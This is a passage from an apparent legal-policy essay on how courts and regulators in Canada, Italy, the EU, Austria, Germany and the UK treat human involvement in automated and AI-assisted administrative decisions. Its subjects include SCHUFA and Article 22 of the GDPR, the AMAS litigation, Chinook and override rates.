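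The Federal Court of Canada described the program more fully in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Chinook is an Excel-based tool that the department developed in 2018. One module arranges an applicant's details, such as age and marital status, in columns, and officers can open the application materials while they use it. Another provides ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. Justice Battista found that Chinook was essentially a system for managing information, and that in its current form it did not influence officers by reworking or characterising the evidence.

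Fatemah Mehrara, also from Iran, had a place on a master's course in management. An officer refused her a study permit, partly because the course did not seem a logical step in her career. She had explained in her study plan that she had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and that she wanted the skills to set up another. Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why this evidence was unconvincing, and he sent the case to a different officer. But he rejected as speculative her complaint that Chinook had restricted the officer's freedom to decide.

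Mehrara also asked the court to drop its usual presumption that an official has considered all the evidence. She argued that an officer who works from a spreadsheet may never open the underlying documents. Battista kept the presumption. In his view, an applicant can overcome it without access to the whole file, by showing that the written reasons do not deal with important evidence.

In *Pintarich*, the judges heard an officer describe what he had and had not thought about. Canadian judges instead presume that the officer thought about the case and then check whether the reasons bear this out. In *Safarian*, a 2023 case that Prehar describes, the court accepted that officers may use stock sentences but required them to have considered the facts. In *Khosravi*, from the same year, the judge added that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".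 An officer's failure to think about the case therefore makes a refusal unlawful in Canada, but there has still been a refusal.

Applicants who challenge the software itself usually lose. In *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the Federal Court of Canada rejected such a challenge because the applicant had no evidence that the Chinook software had made the procedure unfair in his case. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a later case in which the court dismissed a family's concerns as speculation without "clear evidence".

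Such evidence is hard to find, because the department deletes the material that Chinook generates every day. Battista wrote that this "may not reflect best practice", particularly where an application carries a risk indicator. These indicators draw on a separate tool, which searches new applications for patterns linked to outcomes such as misrepresentation in past ones. Mehrara's file had no indicator, so Battista did not need the missing records to decide her case, but he left open that they might matter in another. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) still regards *Haghshenas* as the leading authority and also notes that applicants must show how the technology affected the decision but often cannot get the information to do so.

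Canadian law sometimes protects a person's legitimate expectation that an authority will follow a certain procedure. Falco (2025), in *Decisions made by AI*, suggests that applicants might claim to expect human oversight and analysis, though no court had tested this argument when he wrote. It would help only if the court looked beyond the signature to what the official had done, since a signed refusal already gives the appearance of human oversight.

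A refusal from February 2026 shows how little that appearance may guarantee. Kémy Adé, a health scientist, had applied for permanent residence. The Gleaner (2026) reports that the refusal letter described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or mentioned in her application. The letter disclosed the use of generative AI. But according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, it also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

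If an officer did verify the content, the check missed an obvious mistake, but under the approach in *Haghshenas* the officer still made the decision. That may not harm Adé's chances in court, because the invented duties are in the letter and she can point to them without knowing anything about the AI. An applicant would be much worse off if a false summary misled the officer but the letter gave only a general reason, such as insufficient work experience.

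The Canadian method works best when the error is visible. In November 2026, the court set aside a decision stripping a man of his refugee status because the tribunal had relied on a quotation from a court ruling that does not exist. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the judge found it "completely unclear" how the citation had come about. Nobody had raised AI in the case, the man's lawyer blamed carelessness, and the tribunal's parent body says it directs members not to use AI in their decisions. The judge could correct the error without settling how it arose, because the false quotation supported the tribunal's answer to the central question in the case.

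### Italy: the software's rule is part of the act

In *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), heard a challenge by teachers to an education ministry program that assigned newly hired staff to schools. The program applied fixed rules, and the teachers could not find out why it had given them their posts. No official had weighed each teacher's case, so no person had decided where a particular teacher should work.

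The judges looked instead at the rule inside the program. They accepted that a ministry may automate a large, standardised procedure, but they treated the rule as an administrative rule in mathematical form. Desantis (2019), in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, highlights their term for it, *atto amministrativo informatico* (computerised administrative act). The authority must therefore weigh the competing interests when it sets the rule, because nobody will do so later. The people affected must be able to find out what the rule is, and a court must be able to review whether it is logical and reasonable. The teachers won because they could not learn how the program had distributed the posts.

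The same court, the Consiglio di Stato, developed this approach in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), another dispute over teachers' posts. It allowed authorities to use algorithms even where the law gives them discretion, but set conditions. People must be able to know and understand the rule the algorithm applies. The decision must belong to the body that holds the legal power, and that body must be able to check the result. The software must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for the decision, so a human must be able to confirm or reject its output. In Italy, then, the absence of an official's judgement would be a ground for annulling the act, but the authority could not use it to claim that there had been no act.

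Some Italian judges and scholars were less willing to accept automation. In another 2019 judgment, the regional administrative court for Lazio held that such invasive use of software compromised transparency, participation and access to the file. Nicotra and Varone (2019) ask whether the size and complexity of a procedure can justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases. This objection applies even if the authority publishes its rule in full. A teacher who cares for a disabled parent may understand the rule perfectly and still have nobody to consider her circumstances, unless a person actually checks the decision.

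A court has enforced the duty to disclose the rule against Italy's agency for farm payments. The agency had used a new method to calculate reductions and penalties retroactively, but its notices referred only to a "new algorithm". The court found the notices' reasons inadequate because the agency had neither identified the method nor explained how it worked.

This approach suits programs with fixed rules, because whoever wrote the rule can state it. A rule produced by machine learning has no such author and may consist of several million numbers. An authority could publish them all without helping a claimant understand a refusal. The approach is even harder to apply to a language model that drafts letters, because the model may treat two similar claims differently without any rule that explains the difference.

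### One mistaken letter under each answer

Suppose a woman claims a housing benefit of €300 a month. An official types her details into a program, which applies fixed rules to work out whether she qualifies and sends a letter in the official's name. The official does not read the letter or form a view on the claim.

In one version of the case, the program wrongly leaves out her partner's income and grants her a benefit she isn't entitled to. She receives €1,800 over six months before the office notices. In the other, the program treats a one-time insurance payment as monthly income and refuses her a benefit she is entitled to. The table shows who would bear the consequences of each error, leaving aside any special rules on overpayments.

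| Who decided? | The letter wrongly grants the benefit | The letter wrongly refuses the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The woman: the office can refuse the claim and may ask for the money back | The woman in practice, although her claim is still open in law |
| The official | The office, until it lawfully corrects its decision | The woman, until she successfully challenges the refusal |
| The authority, through its rule | The office, until it lawfully corrects its decision | The woman at first, but the office loses if it cannot explain the rule |

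If nobody decided, as in *Pintarich*, the two letters have the same legal status but different practical effects. The office can disown the grant by showing that the official never considered the claim. The woman could say the same about the refusal and insist on a proper decision, but she is unlikely to know that the official didn't read her claim. The office has no reason to tell her, because the refusal saves it money. If she appeals, the office could even object that there is no decision to appeal against. It also benefits more from this position the less its officials read.

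The Canadian cases all concern refusals or the loss of a status, so applying them to a mistaken grant goes beyond their facts. If the official did decide, the woman can rely on a grant until the office finds a lawful way to change it, and she can challenge a refusal straight away. Her challenge has a good chance if the letter gives the wrong monthly income, but a much poorer one if it contains only a stock sentence saying her income is too high. Even if she wins, a court will often just order a new decision, and she goes without €300 a month while she waits. If she misses the deadline for a challenge, she may lose the benefit altogether.

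Under the Italian approach, the woman can ask for the rule and discover that the program counts single payments as monthly income. That would also help everyone else who has received such a payment. But if the program is sound and the official typed €3,000 instead of €300, she will not find the error in the rule. She needs a record of what the official entered. Pintarich's case was closer to this second kind of error, because no one could tell the court which template Celantano had chosen or why the sentence about interest was in the letter.

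## Legal tests that look at the effect of the output

A court can also look at how the output affected the person, rather than at who made up their mind. Suppose an official reads every housing benefit claim and signs every letter, but refuses any claim that a program gives a high fraud score. The judges in *Pintarich* or *Haghshenas* would readily have found that this official made the decisions. A court that looks at effects may still treat the score itself as a decision, because it leads to the refusals.

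Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, takes this approach. It binds companies as well as public bodies, and its leading case concerns a private credit agency. Austrian judges then applied the reasoning from that case to a public employment service.

### The three conditions of Article 22

In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) divided Article 22 into three conditions. The rule applies only if all of them hold:

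- There is a "decision".
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The condition about effects in Article 22 of the GDPR is broader than the test in IBM's case, because a practical consequence with no legal effect counts if it is serious enough. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

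Article 22 describes a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court reads it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A decision is exempt only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need to rely on such a law, since a claim for benefits is not a contract and people who need the money can hardly refuse consent. Where Article 22 applies, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

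The SCHUFA judgment made it much harder for agencies to argue that a refusal signed by an official did not rest "solely" on a machine. A literal reading of "solely" would make that argument easy.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay what they owe. It uses statistics to group people with similar characteristics, and predicts a person's behaviour from how others in their group behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

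OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret as business information. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to enter into contracts. An agency makes the same argument when it says its fraud score only helps caseworkers. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to the Wiesbaden administrative court. That court asked the Court of Justice whether the score was already a decision under Article 22.

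The Court began with the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect people as well as acts with legal effects, and under the GDPR's introductory text a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

The condition of solely automated processing was then easily met, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the calculation was automated. For public bodies, this is the most important step in the judgment. Because the Court started from the score rather than the bank's refusal, it did not have to ask how much a bank employee had contributed when deciding whether the processing was "solely" automated.

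The bank's behaviour mattered to the condition about effects. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and it had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice reasoned that such a score plays a determining role in granting credit and affects the person at least significantly, so calculating it was itself a decision.

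The Court also said there would be a "lacuna in legal protection" if it treated the score as a preparatory act and only the bank's refusal as a decision. SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so Article 22 would not apply to it, although its calculation largely determined the outcome, and OQ could not demand an explanation from it. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally could not give one, because it received the score without the details behind it.

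IBM had the case against it in writing, but OQ could wait for the bank's final answer and still learn nothing about the calculation behind it.

The judgment does not make a score an administrative decision that a person can appeal in the ordinary way. A claimant who wants the benefit must still challenge the refusal within the usual time limit. Under Article 22, she can also complain to a data protection authority or bring a data protection claim, which might stop the use of the score or reveal how it works.

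The argument about a gap also relied on three parties being involved: the person, the bank and SCHUFA. A public agency that calculates and uses its own score has all the information, so it cannot say that somebody else holds the explanation. But it could still split its procedure into an automated score and a human signature and claim that neither step falls under Article 22. The Court's concern about circumvention applies there too.

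### A risk report that leads to an investigation

SCHUFA's scores led to refused loans. Public bodies more often use scores to choose whom to investigate, and an investigation may end without consequence. Almost four years before the SCHUFA judgment, a Dutch court considered whether being chosen for investigation is a significant effect.

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, known as SyRI, combined personal data from several public bodies and compared them with a risk model that the government kept secret. If the result indicated possible fraud with benefits, taxes or labour rules, the system produced a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. The government argued that a report had no legal consequences of its own, since officials still had to investigate before anyone lost a benefit.

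In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that a SyRI risk report had no legal effect, but held that it significantly affected the private life of the person concerned. The authorities could keep the report and use it for later checks, and people did not automatically learn that a report about them existed. The court left open whether SyRI met the other conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR. It struck down the legislation behind SyRI because the rules did not make the system transparent or verifiable enough to satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government did not appeal.

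The court did not apply Article 22 in full, so the judgment is only persuasive on this point, but its reasoning helps people who have come under suspicion without losing money. Parents whose payments stopped in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would not have needed that reasoning, because they did lose money. The effect may be too slight to count for a family that an official investigates and clears within a day.

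### AMAS: three groups of job-seekers

The fullest public-sector test of the SCHUFA approach comes from Austria. The public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a statistical model in 2016 called AMAS, or "labour market opportunities assistance system". The AMS planned to require advisers to use it from January 2021.

According to the judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the model estimated how likely a job-seeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of information:

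- age group, gender and group of countries
- education, occupational group and previous career
- health impairments and care duties
- the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case

It did not consider motivation, addiction, debts or housing. The result placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

The groups affected what help people received. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the AMS aimed to place people with high prospects quickly and offered those with medium prospects intensive support from its full range of measures. People with low prospects could still use 90–95% of the measures, but not expensive specialist training. A job-seeker whom the model wrongly placed in the low group might therefore miss training that would have got her a job.

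On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, prohibited the AMS from using AMAS from the start of 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the score created new information about people, and that a law would have to expressly permit this. It also considered the scores to be automated decisions under Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final say to advisers, but pointed out that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and were not open to outside review. In some cases, an adviser might rely on the score alone.

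In the first ruling, on 18 December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the AMS's guidelines clearly gave the decision to advisers. The authority had objected that advisers might routinely adopt the scores because appointments had become shorter. The court answered that the system's lawfulness was a separate question from whether the AMS prevented its misuse, and that only its lawfulness was before the court. This made it almost impossible for the authority to win under Article 22, because the court decided the case on the written rules and treated evidence about practice as irrelevant.

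The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and set the first ruling aside two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It held that the score would itself be an automated decision if it decisively determined which group a job-seeker was placed in, and so had legal or similarly significant effects. The advisers' final say did not prevent this, because the bank also had the final say in SCHUFA's case. Separating the score from the later decision might be only a formality.

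The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also explained that training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but did not rule out that the score was decisive. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered, how much weight those other factors carried or how advisers were supposed to use the score. It therefore had to hold a hearing to find out.

If the score turned out to be decisive, the AMS would have to meet the stricter demands of Article 22. The judges accepted that the law on the employment service gave the AMS a sufficient general basis for processing the data, but they found nothing in that law that met those demands. They left the lower court to check whether some other legal rule did.

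The judgment also shows how far Article 22 differs from ordinary administrative law. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that advising job-seekers was not an exercise of official authority. The advice did not end in an administrative decision and was not a step towards one about unemployment benefit, and job-seekers had no legal claim to a particular support plan. Under a test like the one in IBM's case, a job-seeker who tried to challenge her group would probably have had nothing to challenge. But the court accepted that the score used to assign the group could be a "decision" under Article 22.

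### Why the last court found that advisers decided

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again overturned the ban, this time after considering whether the scores were decisive. It concluded that advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", according to PPC Land, which quotes the ruling. *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports the same outcome.

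The court relied on a long list of safeguards, which PPC Land describes:

- An adviser always interviewed the job-seeker before assessing their prospects.
- Training taught advisers to reach their own view and to consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications.
- Advisers could correct the score, and had to do so if their own assessment differed.
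- The program could not overwrite a correction.
- Advisers could read a computer-generated explanation of why the model had put somebody in a group.
- Each regional office had an AMAS representative, whom advisers could ask to check a doubtful result.
- Offices tracked corrections, so that managers could step in if advisers accepted scores as a matter of routine.
- Advisers had to explain their assessment to job-seekers and record any disagreement.
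- Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

Several of these safeguards address weaknesses that made other systems dangerous. Austrian advisers could read an explanation of a score, whereas Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit cases did not know why a score was high. The interview also gave the advisers information that the model lacked, which is the most direct way for a human to add something to a score. On paper, AMAS left more room for judgement than most systems in this field.

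There is much less evidence of what advisers actually did. AMAS had been suspended since January 2021, and the AMS had never made its use compulsory. A pilot had started at the end of 2018, so there could have been figures on how often advisers corrected the scores. PPC Land describes the arrangements for tracking corrections but gives no such figures. The data protection authority cited expert reports on automation bias. The court answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The court was predicting how advisers would behave under those rules, and a lack of indications is weak evidence when hardly anyone has been able to look for them.

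The court's basis for distinguishing SCHUFA is also open to doubt. It stressed that advisers had real authority to depart from the score, but the banks in SCHUFA were also free to lend to somebody with a poor score. The score was decisive there because the banks almost never did. Advisers with full authority and good training might also rarely depart from the score if they have only ten minutes for each appointment.

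The court was in a difficult position, though, because no agency could introduce a new system if it first had to prove how people use it. A regulator that reviews a system in advance can only judge its design, its instructions and any pilot results. It would have been sensible to allow AMAS on condition that the AMS publish how often advisers corrected it, and to review the decision after a year. That is no longer possible. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all its AMAS data after the ban, and that the project is over despite the victory in court.

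Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) examine AMAS and Article 22 in detail. They write that AMAS could bring efficiency and objectivity but poses significant risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure. The five-year litigation produced no finding on how large those risks were in practice.

### Who has to prove that the score mattered

Since SCHUFA, courts in Austria and Germany have agreed that a score falls under Article 22 only if someone relied on it in a way that affected the person scored. They have differed in how they handle proof of this.

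In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided a case about a man who had asked a credit agency how it assessed him. A mail-order company had requested his score in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a shopper may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court considered that sufficient because the score was generally an important factor for the agency's customers.

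The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed, holding that a right to an explanation requires a specific decision about the person concerned, not just the possibility that a score affected them. The lower court had not established whether the mail-order company had refused the man anything, so it was unclear whether the score had guided a decision or how that decision had affected him. The case went back for more findings more than five years after his first request.

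Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a more generous view of the evidence on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a man who had received a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent out about him over the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why. An appeal court in Dresden ordered the company to explain more and held that it did not matter whether the scores had harmed him.

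The Federal Court of Justice held that the calculation was already a decision, but that it significantly affected the man only if a business largely relied on the score when it made, carried out or ended a contract. The judges recognised that customers can rarely see how a bank decides, so they allow a person to rely on timing. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

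Several German appeal courts had been stricter. In a 2025 notice, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, the Munich appeal court (OLG München) had rejected a claim because the claimant had not shown a decision that rested largely on the score. The Federal Court of Justice expressly departed from this approach.

German banks must by law assess creditworthiness themselves, and SCHUFA's side could cite this duty to argue that the score was only one factor. According to Pfitzer, the judges replied that such a duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same reasoning would answer a common defence by public bodies, because a statute that requires an official to consider each case personally is not evidence that the official did so. The Austrian court that approved AMAS, by contrast, gave considerable weight to advisers' duty to depart from the score.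 The German case concerned a person's right to an explanation and the Austrian one a ban on a whole system, but the German reasoning is more convincing about what a written duty can prove.

A woman might learn that a council received a fraud score about her on Monday and refused her claim on Wednesday. Under the German approach, those dates would shift the burden to the side defending the score. In Austria, a court would have to find that the score guided the refusal. The Austrian judgment does not forbid courts to infer this from the timing, but it does not require them to presume it.

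SCHUFA formally won the October appeal. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing. But the Federal Court of Justice also said that, if Article 22 applies, SCHUFA must explain in understandable terms how it rates each kind of data and how it weighs the different kinds against each other. The company must also address obvious questions, such as why the scores vary so widely, but it does not have to disclose the formula.

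### How strong is "strongly"?

The facts made the case easy for the Court of Justice, because a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The court did not say how it would have ruled if banks had refused 70% of people with poor scores, or half of them. The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the judgment contains no threshold, so an agency that wants to comply cannot tell in advance how much reliance is too much.

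To show that an office draws strongly on a score, one needs some idea of what it would have decided without the score. The percentage of high-scoring claims it refuses is not enough by itself. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 100 claims with a fraud score above 80, and each refuses 90 of them. In the first office, the files contain clear evidence of fraud, and officials would have refused the same 90 claims without the score. In the second, officials would have refused only 50 without it. The score therefore changed 40 outcomes in the second office and none in the first, although both refused the same percentage.

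A score's legal status can also depend on which office receives it. Of the two benefits offices that treated a score of 82 differently, only the one with the strict refusal rule has turned it into a decision under the SCHUFA test. If a central agency supplies both offices, it makes decisions about that office's claimants, which is prohibited unless a law authorises the scoring, but only gives advice about the other's. The agency may not know which of its scores are decisions, because that depends on how each office works in practice.

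The effect of SCHUFA's base score also depends on how the score is used. The company says it calculates this score only to inform the person and never sends it to anyone else. If that is true, the base score has no significant effect, even if it is calculated in much the same way as the scores that banks receive.

People who want to find a mistake early therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 22 until somebody has used the score against them, when it is too late to prevent the harm. Hubrig (2026) objects to this in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"). She warns that people who dismiss the October rulings as outdated, because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model, overlook a dangerous choice about the future. Her concern applies at least as strongly to public bodies, whose clients cannot go elsewhere. People can still use the GDPR's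 general right to see the data held about them, but that data may not show how a score was produced.

Martinović (2025) reports that lawyers have praised the SCHUFA judgment as a landmark and criticised it for creating "systemic fissures" in the GDPR. One such strain is that Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automation, but the Court extended it to a score that a human uses afterwards. This protects people like OQ, but courts now have to examine human behaviour under a rule whose wording seems to exclude humans.

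*When is a Decision Automated* argues that the legal categories do not capture systems that assist people in many different ways. It proposes supplementing the concept of an automated decision with a taxonomy for analysing which fundamental rights are at stake. The taxonomy would help with systems that influence a case without dominating it. A court would still need a dividing line to decide whether Article 22 applies.

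### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change would mainly help companies. Public bodies would still normally need a law that authorises their automated decisions and contains safeguards.

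The Datenschutzbehörde, the Austrian authority that had banned AMAS, noted in its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the package went well beyond the technical adjustments for which the EU normally uses an omnibus. It predicted that the Council and the European Parliament would negotiate for at least two to three years, which would keep the present text in force until the end of 2027 or later. The UK already has separate rules, and the EU AI Act uses its own wording for systems that influence decisions.

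The Commission's proposal keeps the reference to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not define how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as such a decision. Even if the proposal became law unchanged, a court considering a system like AMAS would still have to find out what advisers do when they disagree with the score.

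## How to tell whether human involvement is real

In Britain, a person's rights after an automated refusal now depend on how much a human contributed to the decision. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of EU data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit, with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so an official's signature alone is not enough to exempt it from these rules.

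Parliament did not define "meaningful". Article 22A requires only that anyone assessing the involvement consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A fraud score is profiling, so an office that relies heavily on one will find it harder to show that its staff were meaningfully involved.

### What Articles 22A to 22D change

The EU's Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by default. The UK now allows most of them if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

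Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even where AI strongly influenced the outcome. A claimant should therefore either have a person consider her case before the decision or have the right to this afterwards. If the agency wrongly counts a caseworker's click as meaningful involvement, she gets neither. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's public-sector innovation office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, similarly separates two roles of human review. Such review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law may also require it.

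Article 22D lets a government minister specify, in regulations that Parliament must approve, which cases count as having meaningful human involvement and which do not. A future government could use this power to rule that quick approvals are not enough, or that they are.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Office C, the invented benefits office, sent 90 refusals unread after giving caseworkers five days to edit them. Because the caseworkers had an opportunity to change each letter, none of the refusals would be entirely automated under the intelligence services' test, but all 90 would almost certainly be solely automated under Article 22A because nobody used that opportunity.

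### What the regulator looks for

The UK's data protection regulator lists what a reviewer should do in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
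- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit cases without knowing why a score was high would have struggled to meet the last of these criteria. The benefits office that told staff to refuse every claim scoring above 80 unless a supervisor agreed otherwise would have failed the criterion on authority.

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. An office that reads 50 of its 1,000 automated refusals has made the other 950 without human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The review must also take place before the decision affects the person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

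In one of the draft's examples, a manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, and this counts as meaningful involvement. The example does not specify how long the manager should spend on each case. A manager who handles five such warnings a week and one who handles 200 would both fit the description, though the second might only have time to click through them.

Human involvement is harder to judge in simple rule-based software. The draft excludes systems that apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, because the human made that decision. But it also treats the design of a system as too remote from individual cases to count as human involvement. With Robodebt, for example, an agency could argue that people chose the averaging formula and the computer only applied it, although nobody had considered whether the formula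 suited a particular claimant. The better reading is that working out what someone owes from their earnings record is an evaluation of that person, unlike checking the brand of a card.

An agency also has to identify the right decision before it can say whether a human was involved. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that misidentifying it leads to mistakes about whether someone took part at the right point. Suppose software suspends a family's benefit and an official later refuses the claim. The agency might point to the official's careful work on the refusal, but the software had already stopped the family's payments. The ICO's example of a bank account frozen over suspected fraud suggests that the suspension can be a significant decision in itself.

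The guidance is not final. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft under consultation that will inform a statutory code of practice. In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The regulator has evidence that organisations misjudge their own systems. It spoke to 30 employers about recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. Many had described their tools as decision support, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement. The group was small and made up of employers rather than public bodies, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on an agency's description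 of its own system.

A reviewer with time and authority may still know too little about the tool. Huq argues that English public law already addresses this through a duty to inquire, which comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside. The education minister ordered the council to introduce comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time. He lost because he had not found out whether the council could select them without the teachers who threatened not to cooperate. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation may likewise need to know whether the system is suitable and reliable. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, so an agency with a thin but plausible test report might well win.

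### The Uber fine

The largest penalty for automated decisions was imposed on a company, but under the EU's Article 22, which also binds public bodies. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022, software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and blocked accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the platform. The AP also found that Uber had not told them enough about these decisions.

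Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said in its statement, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The word "first" matters for public bodies that offer human review only after a complaint. A driver who regains his account after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income, and a claimant whose benefit stops until she appeals loses income too.

The case is little help in judging weak human review, because the AP found no review at all. CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, refers in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, disputes that it automated permanent deactivations. The AP says the conduct has stopped.

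European regulators have long held that a token review is not enough, a position that *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces to guidelines from 2017. According to PPC Land, a 2025 draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP) goes further by requiring that reviewers have real authority to overrule the algorithm and use it when a case warrants it. An inspector can check whether reviewers have that authority by reading a job description, but checking whether they use it requires evidence of what they do with wrong outputs.

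### How often officials depart from the output

The most common evidence is the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the system's output. Two European systems have well-known override rates.

In 2014, Poland introduced a program that used fixed rules to score unemployed people's answers to a questionnaire and assign each person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Job centre staff could change the profile, so the output was officially advisory. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that staff changed it in 0.58% of all profiled cases, or about one in 170. Poland abandoned the program in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis for the data the program used.

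Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that helps to determine how much protection she receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Eticas Foundation, reported that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of risk assessments. One woman may have several assessments.

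The Spanish override rate is almost nine times the Polish one, but this doesn't show that Spanish officers are more careful. Officers could raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so its override rate leaves out every case where an officer thought the level was too high. Polish staff could choose a different profile, but a clerk who expected a bad result might also have recorded an answer differently before the program calculated it. That change would have affected the outcome without being counted as an override.

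The consequences of missing an error also differ. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in the New York Times in 2024 that 55 of the women in a review of 98 homicides had received a VioGén rating of negligible or low risk. The review covered only women who had died, so this is not the system's error rate, but it shows why a 95% acceptance rate is alarming if officers rarely question low ratings. The rate is much less alarming if most of the 5% they change are low ratings that they raise.

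### What an override rate can hide

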